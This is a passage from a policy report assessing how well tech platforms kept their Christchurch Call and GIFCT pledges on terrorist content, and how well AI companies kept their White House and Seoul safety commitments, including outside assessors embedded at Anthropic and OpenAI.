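A recording of the stream also circulated on fringe sites. James condemned these sites, most notably 4chan, for refusing to moderate their content in any meaningful way. Such sites have little interest in joining a voluntary scheme, so anyone determined to find the video could look there. James's office described the gunman's writings and videos as an "instructional manual" for the next mass shooter (Michigan Public, 2022). James and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, asked state legislators to make it a crime for an attacker to create such images, so they evidently did not think voluntary action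 was enough.

### What Australia's regulator found

The Buffalo attack tested how companies respond in an emergency. The answers that Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained are better evidence of their everyday practice. On 18 March 2024 the regulator sent Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X legally enforceable notices asking what they had done about terrorist and violent extremist material between 1 April 2023 and 29 February 2024. Meta owns WhatsApp, but the regulator treated them as separate providers.

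eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025) summarises the answers. X gave none, because it had challenged the notice before a tribunal, and the case was still running in March 2025. As Twitter, X had signed the Call and promised to report regularly on the terrorist content it found. Telegram, which was not among the Call's first signatories, answered five months late.

Google, Meta, WhatsApp and Telegram used or were introducing hash matching on some services, but they left large gaps. The table includes a correction Google later made.

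| Service | Hash matching for known terrorist material |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes, for exact copies only |
| Google Drive, files that users share | Yes, with partial matching for videos |
| Google Drive, files that users only store | No |
| Messenger and Instagram Direct | Yes, except in end-to-end encrypted messages |
| WhatsApp Channels | Not at launch in June 2023, but in place by May 2024 |
| Telegram private groups and channels | Yes, against material Telegram had already removed |
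| Telegram chats | No |

Some of the gaps exist because end-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading the messages it carries. Telegram gave privacy as its reason for not checking chats. The regulator found this explanation hard to understand, since Telegram checked private groups and channels, which used the same form of encryption as ordinary chats. Telegram also took no hashes from outside sources, so its filters could miss a video that other companies had hashed years earlier. It later told the regulator that it routinely reviewed hash databases compiled by Europol, the EU's police agency.

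Other gaps are harder to excuse because the companies already had the necessary tools. Google checked images uploaded to its Gemini chatbot against hashes of child abuse material but not terrorist material, even though it was already using GIFCT's hashes on YouTube and Drive. Meta had told the regulator in 2022 that it scanned unencrypted messages on Messenger and Instagram Direct for new child abuse material. It had no equivalent tool there for new terrorist material and relied on users to report it.

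The law may explain part of this difference, since American companies have legal duties regarding child abuse images but act mostly voluntarily on terrorist content. Child abuse images are also easier to define than terrorist content.

Companies had made more progress on public livestreams. YouTube, Facebook Live and Instagram Live all had measures to detect terrorist broadcasts. WhatsApp and Messenger Rooms had none for video calls and said their limits of 32 and 50 participants reduced the risk. Telegram had none for group video calls or for livestreams on its channels, which can reach large audiences. It said livestreaming was a generally insignificant part of its service and that users could report problems.

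Anyone could watch YouTube or Facebook Live without logging in, but viewers had to log in to report a terrorist livestream through the service. That requirement is surprising because Facebook first learned of the Christchurch video from outside its own detection systems. A reporting button for all viewers would cost little, though companies may worry about receiving many false reports.

The regulator also asked how long companies took to deal with a user's report. These are the median times for some of their services.

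| Service | Median hours to reach an outcome |
|---|---|
| Google Drive, shared files | 2.9 |
| Facebook news feed | 4.2 |
| YouTube | 4.4 |
| Telegram groups and channels | 15 |
| Instagram feed | 15.5 |
| Telegram chats | 18 |
| WhatsApp Channels | 25.3 |
| Reddit public forums | 31.3 |
| Threads | 59.5 |

None of these times is immediate, although companies may remove much of the worst material before anyone reports it. Meta's times range from about four hours on Facebook to two and a half days on Threads, its newer text service. Despite its reputation, Telegram reported shorter times than Threads or WhatsApp.

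The companies measured different things, so small differences in the table mean little. YouTube's figure comes from a 2022 study of all kinds of rule-breaking videos and covers only reports that needed human review. WhatsApp's figure covers only four users and includes an assumed wait of 24 hours before review. Reddit could time only the reports it had passed to its specialist terrorism team. Some companies did not collect the data needed to tell whether they were removing terrorist material quickly.

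Between March and December 2023, Meta cut its trust and safety workforce, excluding engineers and content moderators, by 27.8%. Google cut its equivalent workforce by 10.7%, although it employed more moderators. WhatsApp had human moderators for terrorist material in only six languages, while Meta had them in 109. The Call does not mention staff numbers, so the companies broke no pledge, but staff are one of the main costs of meeting its commitments.

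Five years after the Christchurch attack, recordings of it were still among the terrorist material Australians most often reported to the regulator. Companies had agreed to remove such material permanently. They have not done so across the internet, though some of the reported copies may have been on services that never signed the Call.

Even answers given under legal compulsion can be incomplete. Google replied to its notice from eSafety in May 2024, and eSafety published its findings in March 2025. It had criticised Google for looking only for exact copies of known material. In May 2025, Google added that YouTube also used machine-learning classifiers to find altered copies and new material, and that Drive had a tool for finding partial matches in shared videos. eSafety published this information in an addendum in July 2025. It had not asked about classifiers, but Google had left the Drive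 tool out of its answer about hash matching.

The addendum also corrected the original findings' figure of 258 user reports of suspected terrorist material generated by Gemini. Google had reviewed those reports under a broader policy on dangerous content, so the number that concerned terrorist material is unknown and could be much smaller.

### Scores on the White House commitments

No regulator has put a similar set of compulsory questions to the companies that signed the White House commitments. The closest substitute is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the companies' own publications to score 16 of them: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

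The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taking the wording from the commitments. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions, which asked whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

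A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. It could therefore score zero because it had done nothing or because it had done the work without publishing evidence of it. Unpublished work is a real possibility, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only a few months before the cut-off.

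Companies did best on watermarking and other ways of showing where audio or video came from, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because it includes the half of the companies that did not make audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight helped run an industry coalition on this subject, so they had a shared technical standard to follow.

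Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but the company scores it describes average 17%.) Companies have good reason to keep some of their defences secret, since a detailed description could help a thief. But at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three questions, so the others could probably have said more.

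The next-worst result was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws wants people to know about the rewards.

Companies tended to do the easy part of a commitment. All 16 joined a forum for sharing information, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them, but none got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

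The scoring was generous in some ways. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the pledge, because the White House text was too vague for a stricter test.

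Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other signatories. The Forum's members are among the largest AI developers and have more staff to do the work and write it up. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models, so promises about securing model weights did not fit their business. These differences could explain the gap even if joining an industry body does not make a company behave better. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023, and the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the way those seven worked.

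### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework, which is easier to check. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the date as 10 February. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul, and four more had joined since.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list of them. The table combines the count in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) with the later status in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

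| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| A draft in February 2025 and a final version that August | xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks in general | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

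About half of the 20 companies published their frameworks by the deadline agreed in Seoul. Nvidia had published its framework by March 2025 but may have been a few weeks late. xAI's draft is dated 20 February, ten days after the summit began. The company then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it (Çelebi, 2025, *xai misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The final version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

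The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged the original 16 signatories more strictly. It found that ten, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, although Meta had published a framework. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-minus.

The governments that had obtained the promise did little in public to follow it up. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. Companies that had published nothing therefore didn't have to explain themselves at the summit, which was supposed to be their deadline.

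The promise covered risk thresholds and withholding a model as well as publishing a document. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks available in March 2025. Eight gave conditions for halting deployment, and seven gave conditions for halting development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On that count, a month after the deadline, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published what they had promised.

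Some companies also qualified their commitments. Meta's framework promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google's said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google's condition is sensible in one respect, because one company's restraint achieves less if its rivals release equally dangerous models. But it also makes the promise weakest under intense competition, when the public would most need it.

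In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

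Low scores are unsurprising, because the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods and AI companies have had a few years. The findings about vague language are more damaging. Frameworks often said a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or left it unclear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. All 12 companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

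Little had changed for the late companies by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, covered nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Two of the seven, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline.

Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which can require a developer to give a safety framework to European officials. Mistral might therefore satisfy the EU without publishing anything, but that would not fulfil its promise in Seoul. When the index gave Mistral the lowest score of the nine, the company told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalised open-source developers. It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders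 can examine open models. This is a fair point about the overall grade, but a company can release open-weight models and still publish a framework, as Meta and Cohere both did.

The institute also surveyed the companies on how far they had put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of the specific measures, while OpenAI and Google said they were still working on theirs. xAI did not respond. The institute relied only on the companies' own answers.

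The promise to hold back a dangerous model has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic did so in February 2026. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to be careful with its grades. It is less of a reason to doubt the policy changes, because the companies published the new versions themselves.

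Companies keep updating their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's framework started at version 1.0 in September 2023, reached version 3.3 in May 2026 and has since moved to version 3.4. Regular revision is desirable in a fast-moving field, but it also lets a company drop commitments that people were relying on.

### Which promises companies kept, and why

In both fields, companies were better at setting up organisations and procedures than at meeting the standards they had agreed to. They expanded GIFCT, created an incident protocol, joined the AI consortium and, in most cases, published frameworks. They did less well at removing all copies of a video, responding quickly on every service, showing how they protect model weights, and committing firmly to withhold a model. This is roughly what the critics predicted. A large company can easily set up an organisation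 or publish a document, and its failure to do so would be obvious.

Google ran classifiers over everything people uploaded to YouTube despite the expense, so cost and visibility do not fully explain what companies did. Platforms also have commercial reasons to keep footage of murders away from users and advertisers, which may be why they did more on public feeds and livestreams than in private messages. AI companies have a similar interest in stopping thieves from copying their models, so their low scores on that commitment may reflect limited disclosure more than weak security.

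Showing that a pledge caused any of this conduct is much harder. The study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, could compare members with non-members over ten years. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once, so their results cannot show what those companies would have done without signing. The researchers recommended that signatories publish reports explaining what they had changed because of their commitments. The Australian notices covered what companies did, but not whether the Call had led them to do it.

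The Future of Life Institute also assessed two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Neither had published a framework, while five of the seven signatories had. The difference may reflect the pledge, but nine companies are too few to establish that, and three of those five had frameworks or were already working on them before the summit. The two signatories without a framework had overall safety scores close to those of the non-signatories. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Mistral 0.33, compared with 0.87 for Alibaba and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

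The timing is better evidence. METR's first comparison of company frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. In March 2025, the month after the Seoul deadline, it covered 12, and several of the new ones had come out within days of the Paris summit. Nine months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same 12 companies. If companies had been publishing purely for their own reasons, a rush in February followed by a halt would have no obvious cause. The deadline probably led several companies to publish, or at least to publish sooner. It cannot have prompted Anthropic's framework, which came out eight months before the Seoul summit.

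The Call also seems to have had some effect. Its signatories expanded GIFCT and prepared for joint responses to attacks soon after promising to do so. But the Christchurch attack, two months before they signed, had already given these companies a reason to act. Facebook was already sharing hashes of the video and improving its detection, and it might have built the incident protocol without any pledge. The Seoul commitments did not follow a similar disaster, so the frameworks that quickly followed are easier to attribute to the pledge.

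That evidence will become less useful. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so a new framework may show only that a company is obeying the law.

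## Could outsiders check?

eSafety learned a good deal about platforms' everyday practice because Australian law let it demand answers. The Christchurch Call gives nobody that power. Companies promised to report regularly on the amount and type of terrorist content they find and remove, but that promise does not cover their other commitments, and the text asks for almost no reporting from governments. Anyone who wanted to check the other commitments had to ask, and the signatories could refuse.

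### The evaluation of the Call

The governments of New Zealand and France carried out the first review of the Call themselves. About 18 months after the launch, they asked signatories how they had carried out their commitments and how effective they thought the Call was. Their *Christchurch Call community consultation* summarises the replies. In April 2021 Ardern and Macron said the review showed significant global progress. An expert on online extremism disagreed, saying he could still find 20 versions of the Christchurch video on Facebook and Instagram, according to Newshub's *Online extremism expert slams Christchurch Call as a failure* (2021).

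Both could be right, since Facebook had removed about 1.5 million copies in the first day alone. But a company describing its own efforts has little reason to mention the copies it missed, so such a review was unlikely to find them. Governments writing about themselves are similarly unlikely to list the commitments they neglected. Public Safety Canada's *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023* thanks Ardern for her leadership and describes Canadian funding for Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that helps small platforms remove terrorist material.

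In May 2022 the Call's Advisory Network began the first independent evaluation. The network had few resources. Its members were volunteers, and New Zealand and France paid for a part-time administrator, according to *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), a cabinet paper from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The network chose ten signatories to evaluate: the governments of Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the companies Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. It sent out surveys and searched for other evidence of what the signatories had done.

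Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, the network's co-chairs, gave some early results that September in *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*. They wrote that signatories needed to connect their policies more closely to the Call, show more clearly that they had considered the effects on human rights, and consult civil society more meaningfully. They also praised the summit for treating civil society as the equal of governments and companies.

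Relations had worsened by the time the signatories saw the network's reports. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that belonged to the network, says the staff who objected were more senior than those who had taken part in the evaluation. According to the Project, the network heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it if it published the reports, and that contact with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members then voted to "bury" the reports, as the Project put it, and the Project left on 9 November 2023.

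New Zealand officials describe the vote differently. Crump (2024), in *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*, quotes their reply to a freedom of information request. They confirmed the Call's secretariat had warned that publication could undermine trust among the signatories, but said the majority had voted to publish a fuller summary of the findings and recommendations. They refused to release the objections, saying this could harm New Zealand's international relations.

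The summary is probably the Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023), a 20-page document dated that November. According to the published findings, the network found plenty of declarations of intent, but it was "much harder to find evidence" that signatories had carried them out. Signatories rarely said when they had acted because of the Call, which made its effect hard to measure.

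It is therefore too strong to say that the findings as a whole were buried. The network's reports to signatories on how well particular governments had complied stayed private, as did the objections to those reports. These would have been the most useful parts for holding a particular government to its promises, because a general finding that signatories have little to show does not embarrass any one of them.

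The Project calls the reports finished, while the officials call them drafts. If they were drafts, some of the objections may have been reasonable requests for corrections. Because the officials kept the objections secret, outsiders can't tell whether signatories were correcting mistakes or hiding failures. The officials also say the network shared the drafts in November 2023. If so, the network received the objections and voted within about nine days, just before the Call's leaders met in Paris on 10 November. That would have left little time to settle disputes about facts.

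The network was in a weak position from the start. Two of the governments it was evaluating, New Zealand and France, led the Call and paid for its administrator. Its members also had reason to compromise, because the network could neither advise governments nor survey them again if they wouldn't speak to it. The Project replied that too many members preferred to withhold criticism to keep their access to officials. RNZ (2023) reported that 11 new members joined the network at the Paris summit, so few others seem to have been put off.

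A spokesperson for the Call told Crump that leaders at the summit had endorsed work on a new way to evaluate signatories that would draw on the network's pilot. Four months after the summit, Howell looked at a report that officials had prepared for New Zealand's new prime minister and found much evidence of meetings. She thought most of the practical gains had come from the platforms themselves, citing a tool for smaller platforms that the Call had promoted but Google had built.

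The DPMC paper told ministers that social media companies had made substantial efforts to improve their recommendation systems, but that the effects were hard to understand without independent study. Another paragraph, evidently about GIFCT, praises the organisation's work on attack footage, but the government blacked out other parts of that paragraph to protect frank advice and negotiations.

### BSR's assessment of GIFCT

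GIFCT let outsiders assess it earlier and published what they wrote. It paid the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights, but BSR kept control of the text. Between December 2020 and May 2021, BSR consulted GIFCT's member companies and about 40 other people and organisations, including academics, officials, victims of terrorism and people whose posts platforms had wrongly restricted. BSR withheld their names so that they could speak candidly. It used the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which companies should look for the harm their work may do to people, prevent it, and provide a remedy when prevention fails.

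BSR assessed GIFCT, not the conduct of its members, and concentrated on what GIFCT should do next. Its assessment was therefore not the outside audit of the hashes that civil liberties groups had asked for in 2020. BSR did recommend that GIFCT investigate how third parties could carry out such reviews and develop a way for researchers to use the database and see the content behind it. It also wanted members to publish information about how they use the database.

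BSR made 47 recommendations and assumed that GIFCT would need three to five years to carry them out. In its transparency report for the period to October 2022, GIFCT (2022) listed 23 of them, two as completed that year and 21 as in progress. The list did not include outside review of the database or access for researchers, though GIFCT may have dealt with some of the other 24 recommendations earlier. The table shows what happened to some of the recommendations.

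| What BSR recommended | What GIFCT did |
|---|---|
| Adopt a human rights policy | Published one in 2022 |
| Set up tiers of membership | Did so in 2022 |
| Create a process for expelling or demoting members that break their commitments | Began yearly reviews of members in July 2022 |
| Create a framework for checking its effects on human rights | Planned to publish one in 2023 |
| Work with outsiders on measures of how members use the database | Left this for discussion in 2023 |
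| Publish minutes of board and advisory committee meetings | Shared them among the board, the committee and its own staff |
| Review after two years whether people from outside the companies should sit on the board | Added two elected seats for member companies, filled for 2026 |

GIFCT quickly carried out several of the organisational recommendations, but it was slower, or did something different, where a recommendation would have given outsiders more information or power. It shares minutes with its advisory committee, but the public still can't read them. GIFCT presents the elected board seats as reflecting BSR's advice. The seats give smaller companies a voice, but BSR had pointed out that "decision-making power rests solely with companies", which is still true.

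GIFCT has also taken over some checks that outsiders used to perform. In 2022 Tech Against Terrorism, which the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports, assessed companies that applied to join and helped review the 18 members that had joined by the end of 2021. GIFCT's own staff now do this work. BSR helped with human rights reviews of five companies in 2025, but GIFCT planned to do those itself from 2026. Companies may get quicker and better-informed help, but GIFCT, which depends on its members for money and wants more members, now decides by itself whether companies meet its standards.

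### Checking the hashes

Because GIFCT holds no original files, only the company that added a hash can normally check it. So in 2022 GIFCT asked several members to review random samples of the hashes they had added. The samples came from three groups: material from organisations on the UN sanctions list, footage from attacks that had activated the incident protocol, and hashes that another member had questioned.

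GIFCT said the members reported no significant errors. They found a "very small number" of hashes with the wrong label and an even smaller number that did not belong in the database, and they corrected or removed them. Those that did not belong all had some link to terrorist or violent extremist material but fell outside the taxonomy. Errors were slightly more common among hashes that another member had questioned, which suggests that members' feedback helps find mistakes.

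This result is hard to judge because GIFCT did not say how many companies took part, how many hashes they examined or how many were wrong. The companies were also reviewing their own earlier decisions, so they may have repeated their mistakes. They could not check a small share of the hashes because they had already deleted the original files.

Another error came to light outside this exercise when a member questioned two hashes. The company that had added them checked again, found that they represented a music video with no violent, graphic or explicit content, and removed them. The feedback system worked as intended in this case, but only because a second company noticed the mistake and reported it. GIFCT did not disclose how the hashes got into the database, how long they had been there or whether other platforms had taken the video down.

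Members seldom give such feedback. By late 2022, 34,014 hashes, or 1.63% of the total, had a second response. About 6% of those had feedback saying that they did not fit the taxonomy. GIFCT noted that these were only 0.097% of the whole database, but that figure counts every hash without feedback as correct. Applying the 6% rate to the whole database, which would give about 125,000 mistaken hashes, would be no more reliable. Members do not choose hashes for comment at random, as GIFCT warned, and some of their disagreements come from differences between their own policies.

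GIFCT said in 2022 that it planned to encourage more feedback. At the end of 2025, about 48,000 of the 2.4 million hashes (2%) had feedback from anyone outside the company that contributed them. GIFCT said the vast majority of this feedback agreed with the contributing company's decision, but it no longer gave a percentage.

More checking would be especially useful for the largest category, glorification of terrorist acts, which Douek considers notoriously vague. About 65% of hashes had that label in 2022, and about 70% at the end of 2025.

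GIFCT has had some outside help with its rules. A working group reviewed the criteria for adding hashes, and START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, helped produce recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to put them into effect during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. Better criteria should reduce future mistakes, but outsiders can't use them to find out how many mistakes there are now.

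### What the transparency reports leave out

GIFCT's reports have become more informative in some respects. The report for 2022 introduced the feedback figures and the results of the members' own check. It also named the 12 services with access to the database and disclosed that five companies had lost access because they had never joined GIFCT. GIFCT reported that it had received no formal government requests for hashed content or for access to the database in the previous year. This is relevant to the fear that officials would use GIFCT to suppress speech, but it does not cover informal requests or requests to member companies. The report for 2025 added the exact number of hashes for each attack and explained more fully why members remove hashes.

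Comparing the two reports raises a question that neither answers. The 2022 report gave each attack's share of the database, so readers can calculate the approximate number of hashes for each.

| Attack | Hashes in late 2022 (calculated) | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch | 92,000 | 90,772 |
| Halle | 33,000 | 32,258 |
| Buffalo | 70,000 | 46,280 |
| Udaipur, India | 214,000 | 119,764 |
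| Memphis, Tennessee | 6,700 | 3,703 |

The figures for Christchurch and Halle hardly changed, but those for Udaipur and Buffalo fell by a combined total of nearly 120,000. Members may have removed duplicates, deleted hashes they could no longer check, found many mistakes, or changed the labels. These explanations have very different implications for the quality of the database, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

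Even the basic figures for 2025 are unclear. GIFCT says in one place that members added about 123,500 hashes that year, and in another that the database grew by about 123,500. Both statements can be true only if members removed almost nothing.

The largest gap concerns what happens to users. GIFCT does not publish how many uploads matched a hash, how many of those the platforms removed, how many users appealed or how many won. If members reported, for example, 100,000 removals after matches, 2,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals, outsiders would know that at least 1% of the removals had been wrong. If most of the successful appeals involved the same few hashes, GIFCT could ask members to review those hashes.

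GIFCT doesn't have these numbers unless its members supply them, and collecting them would take work, especially for a small company. But GIFCT could require members to supply them as a condition of using the database. Its membership criteria currently require a regular transparency report with "numbers of takedowns in general", which a company can provide without mentioning the database.

Outsiders could also audit the hashes, even though GIFCT holds no files. An auditor could draw a random sample of hashes and visit the companies that added them to see the original files. Privacy law would limit how many originals were still available, and companies would have to trust the auditor with violent material. AI companies have recently accepted similar visits from outsiders.

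### Assessors inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

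OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements, which cover METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

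On 5 November, METR published its first major findings about Anthropic, having used internal data to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it planned for. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research.

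Anthropic had discussed the same subject in an August risk report. METR reviewed that report in November and concluded that it understated the acceleration. An outsider reading only Anthropic's published documents could hardly have reached that conclusion.

The redactions were broader than the October announcement might suggest. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up their research. That is a plausible safety concern, but the evidence would also be commercially valuable to Anthropic's rivals, and readers can't judge which reason mattered more. They do know METR's conclusion and that much of the best evidence for it is missing, which is more than the public learned about the withheld reports on the Call.

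On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet this threshold. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work came out only five days earlier and may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not confirm that its current models had already sped up its research as much as METR thought.

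### Who controls the assessor

The table compares these arrangements on who chooses the assessor, what it sees, who can stop publication and what follows a bad finding.

| Arrangement | Who chose the assessor | What it could see | Who could stop publication | What followed criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Network's evaluation of the Call | The network itself | Survey answers and other evidence it could find | The network, which held back its full reports after objections | A published summary and plans for a new evaluation process |
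| BSR's assessment of GIFCT | GIFCT | Interviews, public information and what GIFCT and others supplied | GIFCT had the decision and published in full | GIFCT made some of the changes and reported its own progress |
| Members' check of the hashes | Members checked their own entries | Original files they still held | GIFCT decided what to report | Members corrected or removed hashes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal information, with access like an employee's | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact | Anthropic said it had met its threshold, citing its expectations |
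| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Whatever their agreed scope covers | OpenAI can redact and request delays | Too early to tell |

The Advisory Network was the only assessor here that was both independent and self-appointed, but it had the least access and gave way under pressure. METR needed an invitation, but it saw far more and published an unwelcome conclusion within weeks. Being chosen by the company under assessment is therefore less damaging than it sounds, provided that the terms protect publication. The network had no such terms, so officials could put pressure on it without a veto by making future cooperation depend on what it published.

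Anthropic and OpenAI could put similar pressure on METR. Either could restrict or end METR's access, and an assessor that expects this may soften its findings without being asked. The early evidence is encouraging, since METR's published criticism of Anthropic evidently did not deter OpenAI from announcing its own agreement with METR afterward. But both companies had only just announced these arrangements and would have looked foolish ending them at once. A better test will come when an assessor's finding threatens to delay an important release.

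Because METR assesses two companies, it can compare them, and it would keep some of its access if one shut it out. But this also places heavy reliance on the judgement of a single non-profit, particularly when other researchers can't see the evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI's use of four organisations reduces this risk if their assessments overlap enough for one to notice another's mistakes.

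The comparison with bank examiners is fair for access, but not for power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, and customers, investors and legislators may take notice, but it can't make Anthropic correct a report or postpone a model. BSR and the Advisory Network had no such power over GIFCT or the Call's signatories either.

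No pledge requires other AI companies to admit anyone on these terms. A company that signed the Seoul commitments could say that it involves no outsiders in scrutinising its models and still comply. From 2028, however, Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year.

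## Did the scope stay where it was set?

Outsiders can judge whether a body has done its job only if they know what the job is. The job may change through mission creep, when a coalition's scope grows beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Douek accepted shared hashes for attack footage with qualifications, and only if companies prevented mission creep.

Some expansion is reasonable adaptation, because terrorists change their methods and a body that never changed its rules would soon be of little use. Four questions help to distinguish adaptation from mission creep: whether the body announced the change, whether it gave reasons that follow from its original purpose, whether the people it might harm could object, and whether the body could reverse the change if it went wrong.

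Suppose a database accepts only videos of killings, and its managers want to add instructions for making bombs. If they publish a draft rule, explain how such instructions have led to attacks, take comments for three months and promise a review after a year, they do well on all four questions. If a few companies simply start adding the instructions under an existing label, they do badly, even though the material is just as dangerous. The questions cover how a body changes its scope, so a change that does well on them can still be a mistake.

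### From a UN list to labels for behaviour

GIFCT's founders at first let a company add a hash only if it had removed the image or video as terrorist content and the material came from an organisation on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In practice this meant Islamic State, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and a few others. GIFCT's *Briefing Papers on the Feasibility of Broadening our Hash-Sharing Database’s Taxonomy Framework* (2021) says the scope was this narrow because sharing hashes is sensitive and members needed definitions they could agree on.

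The first expansion came on the day of the Christchurch attack, when GIFCT opened a section of the database for the gunman's material, with hardly any time to consult anyone. The following month it turned this improvised response into a protocol with four conditions. There had to be a real attack, someone had to have recorded or livestreamed it, the footage had to show murder or attempted murder, and it had to be spreading on members' services or so widely elsewhere that it was bound to reach them. These conditions kept the exception small, and by July 2021 GIFCT had used it only twice more, after attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona.

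GIFCT prepared the next change much more carefully. *GIFCT Launches Multi-Stakeholder Effort to Develop an Expanded Taxonomy Framework* (Rasmussen, 2021) announced it that February and promised a published report and a phased plan. GIFCT interviewed all 17 of its members at the time and commissioned five papers from outside experts. The Australian Muslim Advocacy Network helped write one of them, so a group representing Muslims had some say in rules that had until then applied almost entirely to Islamist material.

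In July GIFCT (2021) published the results, which made a strong case for going beyond the UN list. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, left a 1,518-page manifesto. The Christchurch gunman named Breivik's attack as an inspiration in his own manifesto, and the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto. GIFCT's members could not share hashes of any of these documents because none of the three killers belonged to a group on the UN list and the database did not accept PDFs.

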